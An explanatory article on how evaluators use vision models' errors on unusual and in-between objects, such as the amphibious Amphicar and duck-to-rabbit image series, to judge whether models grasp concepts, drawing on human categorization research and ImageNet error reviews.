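# Errors on rare and in-between objects as evidence of what vision models understand

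## Why evaluators study errors on unusual objects

Researchers train computer vision models on large collections of labelled photographs and then measure how often they name the contents of new photographs correctly. The best models do very well by that measure, but they still misname things that a child would find merely odd, such as a car that is also a boat, or a truck rolling backwards behind a tow truck. Evaluators collect such errors as evidence of whether a model has the concept of an object or only a rule that works on typical pictures, which average scores don't show. A "concept" here is whatever lets a person or a model sort, describe and reason about the members of a category, including unfamiliar ones.

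The Amphicar, a small West German convertible of the 1960s, is a convenient test case. It had a pair of propellers at the back and could drive down a boat ramp and keep going in the water. Only 3,878 were built. If an evaluator shows a model a photograph of one halfway down the ramp, with its front wheels already in the lake, the model's possible answers depend first on its label set, the list of categories that a model or benchmark allows as answers.

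### The same car under three vocabularies

*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced a collection of everyday scenes with outlines drawn around the objects. The 2014 release covers 80 categories. To find the words people ordinarily use, the team asked children aged four to eight to name everything they could see. They then dropped categories for which 5,000 examples were hard to find. According to the list in *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021), eight of the categories are vehicles: bicycle, car, motorcycle, airplane, bus, train, truck and boat. The 272 candidate categories that Lin's team considered included no amphibious vehicle.

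With this list, the sensible answers to the photograph are "car" and "boat". Both are true as far as they go, and neither would tell the evaluator much, because a model that knew all about amphibious vehicles and a model that knew nothing about them would have to pick from the same two words. A pair of photographs would do better. If the answer is "car" on the road and "boat" on the lake, for the same Amphicar, then it depends on the surroundings and not on the vehicle. (A person forced to choose might well do the same.)

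A better word is "amphibian", which in ImageNet means a vehicle rather than an animal. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version of ImageNet that most researchers use, and "amphibian" is one of its 1,000 categories, or classes. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) gives the full name of the class as "amphibian, amphibious vehicle" and lists it near the go-kart and the snowplow. Open English Wordnet, a descendant of the dictionary from which ImageNet took its classes, defines it as "a flat-bottomed motor vehicle that can travel on land or water".

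If a model labels a photo of an Amphicar, a car that also travels on water, as "amphibian", that is some evidence that it has learned which features go together, since every ImageNet class has at least 732 training images. But ImageNet's classes also include "convertible" and "speedboat". ImageNet's builders made sure that no class is an ancestor of another, so the list never includes both "dog" and "beagle". An object can still belong to two classes on different branches, and an Amphicar with its top down is also a convertible. A model that answers "convertible" may have missed the car's boat-like features, or it may have recognized them all and ranked "convertible" slightly above "amphibian".

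Other models answer in free text. Shown an Amphicar, such a model might answer "Amphicar", "an amphibious car entering a lake", "a vintage convertible stuck in floodwater", or just "car". The floodwater answer is the most revealing, because it accounts for everything visible and still gets the object wrong. "Amphicar" is impressive, but the model could have learned the name from many captioned pictures of that car without understanding why it floats. "Car" is weak evidence of ignorance. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) reports that when such models name objects freely, their answers are mostly correct but tend to be too generic. Even when its experiments took the best of 64 attempts at each picture, a decent share of the answers was still generic or less specific than the label, especially where the categories were very narrow.

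### How a model gets from a picture to a name

An image classifier, a model that assigns an image one or more labels from a fixed list, ends in a row of numbers, one score per category. The usual last step is a function known as softmax, which turns the scores z₁ … z_K into shares that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns the classifier's scores into shares, and the answer is the category with the largest share. A toy classifier with only the categories "car" and "boat" would turn scores of 2 and 1 into shares of 73% and 27%, and answer "car". Scores of 6 and 6 would become 50% and 50%, as would scores of −6 and −6. An Amphicar might well produce two high scores and a teapot two low ones, but the shares would not distinguish them. This kind of classifier cannot answer "both" or "neither", and an even split between two categories does not mean that it has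 detected features of both.

An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score, so it can draw both a "car" box and a "boat" box around the same Amphicar. That is about as close to the truth as COCO's list of categories permits. In the scoring procedure that Russakovsky's team describes, a box counts as correct only if it sufficiently overlaps a box that human annotators drew for the same category. The standard requirement is that the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. If the annotators drew only a "car" box, the "boat" box counts as a false detection. A detector can also return no boxes if no score clears the threshold.

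A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in free text. In the usual design a vision encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model takes these in along with the question and writes its answer piece by piece. Since there is no built-in list, an evaluator who wants a score has to turn the text into a category somehow, and the choice of method matters a great deal. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three:

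- The model answers freely, and a text encoder finds the class name closest in meaning to the answer.
- The model picks from four options, one of them correct.
- The model sees all 1,000 class names in the prompt and has to return one.

In one test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified the same 625 images with different sets of options. It chose the recorded label 99.6% of the time when the alternatives were three random classes, 90.7% when they were three classes that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had the full list. A model can pick "amphibian" over "frying pan", "beagle" and "accordion" without knowing anything about amphibious cars, whereas alternatives such as "convertible", "speedboat" and "tank" would test that knowledge.

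Using the full list creates another problem, because models sometimes return a name that is not on it. GPT-4o did so on 5.3% of images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, on 26.8%. Strict scoring marks all of these answers wrong, even "amphibious car" for the class listed as "amphibian". The wording of the list can also mislead models. Open English Wordnet has three nouns spelled "amphibian", one for the vehicle, one for an aircraft and one for the animal. In a list full of frogs and salamanders, a language model may take the word to mean the animal and not choose it for a picture of a convertible.

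### Kinds of unusual object

"Unusual" covers several things that evaluators need to keep apart, and the Amphicar is more than one of them.

| Kind | Meaning | Does the Amphicar qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| In-between object | An object with the defining features of two categories | Yes, car and boat |
| Out-of-vocabulary object | An object whose true category is missing from the label set | In COCO yes, in ImageNet no |
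| Non-prototypical example | A true member of a category that looks unlike its typical members | Yes, as a car and even more as a boat |
| Rare category | A category with few examples in training data or in a benchmark | Not in ImageNet, where "amphibian" has as many test images as any other class |
| Fine-grained category | A narrow category whose members look much like those of its neighbours | Only if the task is to tell it from other amphibious cars |

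An object is out of vocabulary only relative to a particular list of classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a photograph of two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a species with no ImageNet class. The recorded label is "coral reef", and the classifier predicted "rock beauty", the most similar fish on the list. In an example from Kisel's team, the model's own answer was missing from the list. GPT-4o named a bird "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class, and the nearest class was "albatross".

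Whether an object is rare also depends on the dataset. Lin's team point out that SUN, an older collection of scenes, has 20,213 labelled walls but only 349 boats, so "boat" is a rare category there, however many boats there are in the world. The reverse is true of the Amphicar, which is rare in the world but belongs to a class with many examples.

A non-prototypical example can belong to an ordinary category. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, show a stove that a strong classifier mistook for a hamper. Errors on fine-grained categories are different. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, and most people could not name them either, so a model that confuses two of them shows a lack of expertise rather than confusion about dogs.

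### What an average leaves out

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the model's first answer matches the single recorded label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe it as still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. They checked ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually report their results, and found that about 12% of the labels are wrong, a third of the images need more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing on ImageNet's list of labels. The extra labels often belong to other objects in the image. For example, Peychev's team reproduce a picture of an ox with a barn and a fence, for which the only recorded label is "ox". A single object can also need two labels, as with the Amphicar or a woollen cardigan that Volkov's team mention.

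Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model's first answer matches the recorded label. The usual fix is multi-label accuracy, which accepts any label judged correct for the image. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) proposed a version of it so that models would no longer be penalised for correct answers that differed from the recorded label. The change helps some models more than others. With the new labels from Volkov's team, GPT-5.4's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, which suggests that some of its apparent vision errors were due to poor labelling. The score of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own training labels, stayed at about 91%.

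Multi-label accuracy counts "convertible" as a correct answer for the Amphicar if an annotator added that label. Beyer's team found that 40% of the convertibles they relabelled also count as pictures of a "car wheel", which is another ImageNet class. A model that labels an Amphicar "car wheel" can therefore get full marks without identifying what kind of vehicle it is.

Neither measure is much use for finding a fault confined to one kind of object. The validation set has exactly 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. If two models give the same answers on everything except amphibious vehicles, and one gets all of those right while the other gets them all wrong, they differ by 50 answers in 50,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If only five of the 50 images show an amphibious car, getting all five wrong lowers accuracy by 0.01 points. By comparison, the 12% of labels that are wrong amount to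 about 6,000 images.

Overall accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall. A model with 90% accuracy on 50,000 images makes 5,000 mistakes, whether it makes five in every class or gets 100 classes entirely wrong and the other 900 entirely right. The problem is worse in COCO, because an object without its own category has no score. Peychev's team compared 962 models and found that the share of severe mistakes falls as top-1 accuracy rises, so averages do carry some information about bad errors. But someone who has to rely on one model near a boat ramp needs to know how that model handles the ramp, which a trend across models doesn't show. Vasudevan and colleagues report from their work with production teams that reviewing individual failures by hand can reveal what aggregate measures miss.

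### Two readings of an error

Suppose a model calls the Amphicar, which has both a hull and wheels, a speedboat. The model may lack the concept of a speedboat and have learned only to apply the label to smooth hulls near water. That rule works for nearly every picture in the test but fails on the Amphicar. If so, the error matters far beyond Amphicars, because the model used the same rule to label ordinary boats correctly, and those correct answers were never good evidence that it had the concept.

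Errors on unusual objects may instead reflect faults in the test. The recorded label may be wrong or incomplete, or the vocabulary may lack the right name. A photo may hide an Amphicar's wheels under water, so that even its owner would hesitate. The evaluator may also have chosen the strangest vehicles available, including some that people classify differently or would say belong to a category only to some degree. When Vasudevan's team reviewed a strong classifier's apparent mistakes on ImageNet, they found that nearly half were not clear mistakes, though about 40% of the rest were errors that most people would find obvious.

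The two readings lead to different predictions. If the error comes from the label, the vocabulary or the picture, it should disappear once the model can answer in its own words or is given a photograph that shows the wheels. If the model lacks the concept, the error should persist after those changes and appear in answers to other questions, such as whether the vehicle could drive home from the lake. Both problems can also occur in one model, and a single photograph of an Amphicar is not enough to tell them apart.

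## The right answer for an object between two categories

An evaluator needs a right answer in order to mark others wrong, and it isn't obvious that an Amphicar has exactly one. Psychologists studying how people sort objects into categories faced the same problem. They found that people agree closely about some objects and hardly at all about others.

### How people sort borderline objects

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to judge how good various things were as examples of a category. Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, reports that people overwhelmingly agree in these judgments, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. In a list of 20 vehicles from a study by Rosch and Mervis, reprinted by the textbook publisher Macmillan, car ranks first, boat ninth, horse 16th and elevator last. Rosch and Mervis found that the most typical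 members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with neighbouring categories. By that measure an Amphicar is a poor example of a car, because it has propellers and a hull, as boats do.

People take longer to confirm that a poor example belongs to its category, and children learn the good examples first. So a model's lower confidence about an odd car than about an ordinary one doesn't show that it lacks the concept. Rosch points out that English also marks this difference, since people say a penguin is "technically" a bird but wouldn't say that of a robin.

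An atypical member of a category can still have a definite right answer. A penguin is a bird, and anyone who calls it a fish is wrong. The right answer is harder to define for objects whose category membership is in doubt.

In 1973, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels whose shapes varied between cups, mugs and bowls. According to the summary in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021), people named the typical shapes consistently but gave different names to the intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. In Labov's figures, reproduced in Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's course material *Sémantique distributionnelle*, the name shifts from "cup" to "bowl" as the vessel gets relatively wider, and food in the vessel makes "bowl" more likely. The same shape can therefore have two defensible names. Someone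 who calls an Amphicar a car on the road and a boat on the lake is using words much as Labov's subjects did, and a model that does the same has not necessarily made a mistake.

Andersen (1975), in *Cups and glasses*, hypothesized that children first apply a word like "cup" based on one or two visible features, with a definite cut-off, and learn only later that the boundary is vague. If this is right, a sharp boundary is not evidence of a mature concept.

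Disagreement between people might only mean that each draws a sharp boundary in a slightly different place. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, could check this because they had thirty students decide twice, in separate sessions, whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that an apple is a fruit and that a cucumber is not furniture. On intermediate items, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers between sessions. Answers to some items split 53% to 47%.

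*Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that up to 22% of answers on borderline items changed. This limits how accurate any model could be. If a student's two answers are independent and the chance of "yes" is the same both times, a 22% rate of change means the student gives the more common answer about 87% of the time, so even a perfect model of that student would be wrong about one time in eight if it had to give a single answer.

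These wavering answers still follow a pattern. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the same data and found that the chance of a "yes" rises with how typical the item is, following a threshold curve. Some of the systematic departures from the curve came from items that people didn't know well or that they associated with the category for other reasons.

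The psychologist Frank Keil showed that appearance does not always determine what category something belongs to. In one of his stories, doctors turn a raccoon into something that resembles a skunk. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a filmed demonstration of the method, gives a version for children in which the doctors dye the animal's fur black, bleach a white stripe down its back and add a sack of smelly stuff. According to Kelemen and Carey (2007), adults do not count an animal as a skunk if its skunk-like features come from surgery, or if its parents and babies are not skunks. Things that people make are treated differently. If the doctors saw the handle and spout off a coffeepot and fill it with bird food, then according to the JoVE video, children should readily accept that it is now a bird feeder.

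A photograph of the altered raccoon doesn't show its history. A model that answers "skunk" gives the best answer the picture supports, while a person who heard the story will say "raccoon", so an evaluator can't learn anything about the model's concept of a skunk from the difference. A fair comparison gives people and models the same evidence. A picture of a vehicle usually shows more of what determines its category, since a car whose owner has removed the wheels and fitted an outboard motor is arguably a boat now, even though it was built as a car.

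### When one label is the wrong standard

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people call a photograph of an Amphicar a car and 40 call it a boat. A dataset with one label per image records "car", so a model that answers "boat" gets no credit, just as if it had answered "teapot". More careful annotation might fix the ImageNet labels that are simply wrong, but it would not solve this problem, because the 40 people who said "boat" did not overlook anything.

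Multi-label accuracy would accept both answers, which is an improvement. But it treats every answer as either right or wrong, so somebody must decide whether a name that five people in 100 would use counts as correct. It also can't distinguish a photograph on which people are evenly divided between two names from one that almost everybody calls a car.

A model can still be clearly wrong about an object that falls between two categories. People disagree about whether the Amphicar is a car or a boat, but they agree that it isn't a teapot, so a model that calls it one is wrong. An evaluator who wants clear evidence that a model lacks a concept should look first for answers that practically no one would give.

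The spread of ordinary people's answers is a much better standard for in-between objects than for fine-grained categories. For everyday words such as "cup" and "boat", there is no higher authority than the people who use them. A species of fish or a breed of dog does have a higher authority, so an answer about the breed can be wrong even if 90 people out of 100 give it.

### Scoring a model against the spread of answers

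In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recorded the full spread of people's answers for the 10,000 images in the standard CIFAR10 test set. CIFAR10 is a collection of photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten categories that include automobile, truck, ship, cat and dog. The team recruited 2,571 people online, each of whom sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten labels. After dropping 14 people who failed checks with obvious images, the team had 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

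To compare a model with these answers, they used a measure called cross-entropy. For one image it is

H = −Σ p_people(c) × log p_model(c)

where the sum runs over the categories c, p_people is the share of people who chose a category and p_model is the share that the model's softmax gives it. Lower is better. A model does badly if it gives almost nothing to an answer that many people chose. For the photograph that 60% of people call a car and 40% a boat, three imaginary models would score as follows, with natural logarithms:

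| Model's shares | Top-1 accuracy, if the label is "car" | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% car, 40% boat | Right | 0.67 |
| 35% car, 65% boat | Wrong | 0.80 |
| 95% car, 5% boat | Right | 1.23 |

The best possible score here is 0.67, which a model gets by matching people exactly. The model that leans towards "boat" is marked wrong under top-1 accuracy, but it comes closer to people's answers than the model that is nearly certain of "car".

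Peterson's team found that classifiers trained in the usual way, on single labels, matched people's uncertainty poorly. VGG, a widely used design, scored 0.71 against people's answers and 0.26 against the recorded labels, where lower is better. Further training on additional images lowered the first score to 0.54 when the team used the recorded labels and to 0.34 when they used people's answers. All tests used held-out images. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee a better match. Shake-Shake, the most advanced of the eight designs tested, was not among the three that matched people best.

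Training on people's answers also improved accuracy on less familiar images. In a separate experiment, the team trained classifiers from scratch on either single labels or people's answers, then tested them on images from ImageNet classes outside the usual ten, counting a zebra as a horse and a gazelle as a deer. Average accuracy was 49.4% with single labels and 51.4% with people's answers. On ordinary CIFAR10 images, it rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. These gains are small, but they suggest that information about which categories people find similar helps a model somewhat in classifying unusual members of a category.

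The team chose low-resolution images because people hardly disagree about sharp photographs of objects in categories that don't overlap. Some of the recorded disagreement must therefore come from people who couldn't make out a blurry picture and would have agreed about a sharper one. When people split evenly over an Amphicar in good light, however, they can see the whole object and still differ about its name. Cross-entropy treats the two splits alike. None of the ten buttons was labeled "both", so we also can't tell from the data whether a person who clicked "ship" had ruled out "automobile". And with 51 judgments per image, a true share of 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small mismatches between a model and the recorded spread may just be sampling error.

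Vision-language models need a variant of this approach because they answer in free text. In *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs*, Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024) compared the range of expressions used by these models and by people, including for uncommon or novel objects that lack an agreed name. Some models came close to people's distribution of nouns and attributes, but all of them failed with quantifiers such as "few" and "most". This suggests that a model can reproduce the variety in people's names for things without matching their other judgments about the same kind of picture.

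### Finding the boundary between a duck and a rabbit

Labov could vary the width of a cup in a drawing, and image generators now let researchers do something similar with whole animals. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) made a series of pictures running from duck to rabbit. They measured the category boundary for people and for classifiers, which is the point in the series where an observer gives each answer half the time.

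The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a program that generates images from text. It first converts a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the phrase's meaning. Hu's team took the embeddings for "a duck" and "a rabbit" and mixed them:

mixed embedding = (1 − a) × duck + a × rabbit

At a = 0 the prompt is pure duck, and at a = 1 it is pure rabbit. The team used five mixtures, from a = 0.3 to a = 0.7. They combined each with six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt, and generated ten pictures for every combination, 300 in all.

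Twenty people took part, and the team excluded one for unrealistic responses. Each picture appeared for half a second, then the person had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Everyone judged all 300 pictures in random order.

The eight classifiers had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the team had to convert their outputs into a choice between duck and rabbit. For each picture, the team averaged the softmax probabilities of two duck classes (drake and red-breasted merganser) and of three rabbit classes (wood rabbit, hare and Angora), then rescaled the two averages to add up to one. If the result was 70% rabbit, a simulated participant answered "rabbit" with a probability of 70%. The team repeated this random draw 19 times for all the pictures, to match the number of real participants.

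They could then fit the same curve to everybody's answers. In its simplest form it is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(a − PSE)])

P is the probability of answering "rabbit" and a is the mixture. PSE stands for "point of subjective equality", the psychologists' term for the category boundary. When a equals PSE, the exponential equals 1 and P is one half. The number b sets how abruptly the answers change. At the boundary the slope of the curve is b/4, which Hu's team call sensitivity and which amounts to the sharpness of the boundary. (The version they fitted also allows for an observer who sometimes gives the unlikely answer even at the extremes, which lowers the slope a little.)

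To see what a shift in the boundary does, suppose a person and a model both have b = 20, but the person's boundary is at 0.50 and the model's is at 0.42. Both look at a picture with a = 0.45, slightly on the duck side of the middle.

- For the person, b(a − PSE) is 20 × (−0.05) = −1, so P = 1/(1 + e¹), or 27%.
- For the model it is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, so P = 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or 65%.

The person usually answers "duck" and the model usually answers "rabbit". But both can tell the two animals apart, since both would answer "rabbit" less than once in a thousand times at a = 0 and almost always at a = 1. If an evaluator had labelled the picture "duck" and marked the model wrong, the error would reflect a boundary 0.08 closer to the duck end than the person's. It would not show that the model lacks the concept of a duck.

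A difference in sharpness can also produce different answers. With the boundary still at 0.50, the person with b = 20 would answer "rabbit" to the same picture 27% of the time and an observer with b = 60 only 5% of the time, though both would usually choose the other animal.

The real results look a good deal like the invented case. Here they are for a guidance scale of 7.5, in the middle of the range:

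| Measure | People | Range of the eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Duck–rabbit boundary | 0.480 | 0.399 to 0.455 |
| Duck–rabbit sharpness | 6.37 | 7.09 to 8.54 |
| Elephant–rabbit boundary | 0.501 | 0.461 to 0.523 |
| Elephant–rabbit sharpness | 6.28 | 6.96 to 8.44 |

In the duck–rabbit series, every classifier switched from "duck" to "rabbit" closer to the duck end than people did, at all six guidance settings. The classifiers switched while the prompt still leaned towards "duck". To check that they could tell the animals apart, the team showed them 120 pictures from pure prompts. Seven classifiers got every one right, and AlexNet, the oldest of the eight, missed one. So the disagreement with people was about the pictures in the middle.

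The team repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits and 20 new participants. People were again closer to the midpoint in most comparisons, but the gap between people and classifiers was smaller and less consistent. At the lowest guidance setting, seven of the eight classifiers were closer to the midpoint than people. AlexNet leaned towards "elephant" throughout. A classifier's boundary with "rabbit" evidently depends on which other animal is in the series, so a single pair of animals can't show that a model has a general bias towards rabbits.

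The finding about sharpness is weaker. Classifiers mostly switched more abruptly than people, but at the highest guidance setting in the elephant–rabbit series, five of the eight switched more gradually. Many of the published 95% intervals for sharpness also do not contain their own estimates. For example, the human value of 6.37 has an interval of 4.38 to 5.90. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, and so is its meaning, since Hu and colleagues mention internal noise, decision strategies and tiredness during the experiment as possible reasons people switched more gradually.

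How the classifiers' answers were converted into "duck" or "rabbit" could also affect the result. Rescaling the duck and rabbit shares discards whatever a classifier gave to the other 995 classes. If a classifier gave most of the total to "goose", another ImageNet class, and tiny shares to the selected ducks and rabbits, its answer depended only on those tiny shares. People also had only two buttons, but nobody knows whether they would have said "goose" if they could.

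The midpoint of the series is also questionable, because a picture made halfway between two embeddings in one program is not necessarily half duck and half rabbit. People's boundary is a better point of comparison than a = 0.5. Even then, the team could not tell whether the gap comes from how the classifiers learned or from peculiarities of generated pictures. They used one image generator and two pairs of animals, and they tested no vision-language models. The classifiers' designs made surprisingly little difference. CORnet, whose structure imitates the brain's visual system, was no more like people than the others.

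### Pictures that make two models disagree

A series of pictures between two categories gives an evaluator many borderline cases, but all models may classify most of them the same way. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) searched for pictures that models classify differently, then asked people which model was right. No one has to supply a correct label beforehand. If one model detects a cat and no horse, and another detects a horse and no cat, people can't fully agree with both.

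The search starts with a picture of random noise. A computer then changes the pixels little by little to raise a score. For models A and B and the categories cat and horse, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

min { p_A(cat), 1 − p_A(horse), p_B(horse), 1 − p_B(cat) }

Each model gives a separate probability for each category, so unlike a softmax classifier, it can detect both animals or neither. The score is high only if A is confident of a cat and no horse, while B is confident of a horse and no cat. Suppose A gives 90% to cat and 10% to horse, and B gives 80% to horse and 15% to cat. A's confidences are then 0.90 for a cat and 0.90 for no horse, and B's are 0.80 for a horse and 0.85 for no cat. The score is the lowest of these, 0.80. If B switched to "cat" and gave horse only 10%, the score would fall to 0.10 or less. The team treated a score of 0.75 as sufficient. The search can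 fail, for example if the two models divide up the possible pictures in exactly the same way.

The people who judged the results rated how likely each category was to be present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Their ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so they could say that a picture showed two things or nothing. This suits in-between objects better than a forced choice does. Someone who thinks an Amphicar is fully a car and fully a boat can say so, and that rating counts partly against a model that labels it only a car or only a boat.

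In one experiment, 30 people rated 720 such pictures of handwritten digits, along with 100 ordinary digits, and the team compared the ratings with those of nine models. In another, 60 people rated pictures made for seven models of the CIFAR10 categories. Half of them saw one batch of 420 pictures and half saw another, together with 60 ordinary photographs.

When the team made pictures that set two ordinary classifiers against each other, people often saw nothing recognizable in them, even though both classifiers confidently detected something. Such a picture is evidence against both classifiers. One digit classifier still found digits in meaningless patterns after training on many non-digits. Models that had learned what pictures of each category generally look like, as well as how to tell the categories apart, matched people better over the full set of pictures.

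The ranking changed when the team excluded the controversial pictures and looked only at ordinary ones. On ordinary digits, the plain classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the model that had done best overall. On ordinary photographs, the best predictor was a classifier first trained on ImageNet, which had not done best overall either.

None of the models predicted a person's ratings as well as the average rating of the other participants did. That average is a fairer standard than perfect prediction because people disagree with one another.

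However, most of these pictures are nothing like an Amphicar. A pattern that one network classifies as a cat and another as a horse need not show a possible animal, let alone one between the two. It can reveal that a model's classification rule accepts meaningless input, but a model could reject all such patterns and still mishandle a real vehicle with both wheels and a hull. The method also needs many more searches as the number of labels grows. Ten categories have 45 pairs, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes have 499,500, and each pair needs a separate search for every two models compared. Golan and colleagues suggest sampling some combinations, which leaves the evaluator to decide which pairs of categories are worth testing.

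## The errors that remain when accuracy is high

When a model gets very few ordinary photographs wrong, people can look at every mistake. Vasudevan and colleagues did this in 2022 with ViT-3B, an image classifier with a multi-label accuracy of 96.3% on part of ImageNet's validation set. Earlier reviewers had checked these images and added labels where needed, but ViT-3B still gave an answer outside the recorded labels on 676 of them.

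### Deciding what counts as a mistake

The team's five members reviewed the images themselves. For each image they could see the model's answer, its softmax probability, the recorded labels and any answers that earlier reviewers had rejected. They decided what a class covers based on its validation images, even where those didn't match their own idea of the word. If they disagreed about an image, they discussed it before a final vote. In a fair number of these cases, one reviewer had found evidence that all the others had missed.

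The team reviewed 676 of the model's apparent mistakes, starting with 221 answers that no earlier reviewer had judged. In 140 of these cases, they found that the answer was right or the label was wrong. They then went through the remaining 536 images again in more detail and discarded another 158, including at least 77 that an earlier panel had judged to be mistakes. In total, they discarded 298 cases as correct, unclear or badly labelled, which left 378 mistakes and raised the model's measured accuracy to 97.9%.

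In one of the discarded mistakes, the model had labelled a yellow car a taxi. Nothing but the colour marked it as one. The reviewers recognized a landmark bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and searched for pictures of taxis there. They found the same type of car with the same style of licence plate, so "taxi" was correct. But the model may have learned only that yellow cars are taxis, and that rule would fail on a private yellow car.

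The reviewers looked only at images that the model had apparently got wrong. If a label was wrong and the model gave the same wrong answer, the answer counted as correct and nobody checked it.

### Four types of mistake

The team sorted the 378 remaining mistakes into four types:

| Type | What happened | Example | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model confused two similar classes, one of which was right | A wall clock called a sundial | 242 | 64.0% |
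| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | The model named a class that resembles an object with no class of its own | A chinchilla called a hamster | 54 | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | The model named something that was absent, perhaps because of what was around it | A desk with a monitor and mouse called a desktop computer | 52 | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | The object was an unusual member of its class and looked like something else | A stove called a hamper | 30 | 7.9% |

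These types of error differ in how much they show about whether a model has a concept. ImageNet has no class for chinchillas and labels that picture "syringe". A model that outputs "hamster" has detected the animal and chosen the closest available class, as many people would.

The desktop computer error is more worrying. The picture showed a desktop computer's usual surroundings but no computer, so the model may have been responding to the desk. The team called this type of error "spurious correlation", but they also used the label for answers that matched nothing in the picture and had no obvious source. In some cases, the label is therefore a guess about the cause, and nobody altered the pictures to test it.

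Non-prototypical mistakes are the most like the Amphicar case, and there were only 30 of them. ImageNet's photographs came from web searches for the name of each class, so they mostly show typical members. The count may be low just because the test contains few unusual objects.

To check the sorting, the team measured how far apart the right and wrong classes were in WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's classes. The reviewers had classified 80.9% of the mistakes as fine-grained when the two classes shared a parent, and 54.3% when they were three levels apart. WordNet couldn't have replaced the reviewers, though, because it puts "goblet" and "vase" four levels apart even though they look alike.

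The reviewers also rated 155 of the 378 mistakes, about 41%, as major, meaning that a person who understands the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one major mistake, the model called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The pieces did look a bit like jigsaw pieces, but hardly anybody would give that answer. Calling a ring of dough a bagel, as in the paper's title, would be much easier to defend, because the dough eventually becomes a bagel. In a minor mistake, the model confused two dog breeds, calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees.

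An error's type and its severity are separate judgments. Not all fine-grained mistakes can be dismissed as a lack of expertise, since people with no special knowledge of clocks can tell a wall clock from a sundial.

The pattern also appeared with a second model and a second set of photographs. Greedy Soups, a classifier made by averaging the weights of several trained models, made 249 mistakes after review. The four types made up similar shares of the mistakes as they had for ViT-3B, and 35.7% of the mistakes were major, or about 89 compared with ViT-3B's 155. The team also sampled 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, a later collection of photographs for the same classes. Reviewers threw out 47 of them, and 41.5% of the rest were major.

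No small group of classes caused most of the errors. Most of the confused pairs came up only once or twice, so extra training images for a few classes would not fix much. The data also contains a labeling fault. The training set includes exact copies of 797 validation images, each with a different label from the one in the validation set. A model that memorized those training labels would lose accuracy on the matching validation images.

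### Comparison with a trained person

The team took its human standard from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), in which five people trained on the 1,000 classes and then took a test. At the time, only the newest models matched the best of the five. On the 590 classes of objects, people were still 4% ahead of the best model on ImageNet and 11% ahead on ImageNetV2. Every model did worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while people did equally well on both.

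Vasudevan's team scored the best person's answers again with the corrected labels, on the 1,000 images that the person had seen:

| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Both models beat the person on organisms and lost to the person on objects. The person's lead over Greedy Soups on objects, 99.0% to 98.8%, is too small to mean much, because it amounts to one or two photographs if about 590 of the 1,000 images show objects. The models' lead on organisms is about a dozen photographs. The corrections may also have favoured the models slightly, because they came from reviewing the models' rejected answers and not the person's.

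The models outperformed people overall because they did better on the classes where expertise matters most. This doesn't show that they handle odd objects as well as people do, and 1,000 ordinary photographs would contain few such objects.

### The 68 worst images

The team then collected the clearest failures into a small test called ImageNet-M, where M stands for "major". They started with the images on which ViT-3B made a major mistake and kept those on which at least three of four strong models did. This left 68 images: 36 with fine-grained mistakes, 15 with spurious correlations, 12 with out-of-vocabulary objects and five with non-prototypical examples. The reviewers tried to list every correct label for each image, including labels that no model had yet proposed, so a perfect score should be possible.

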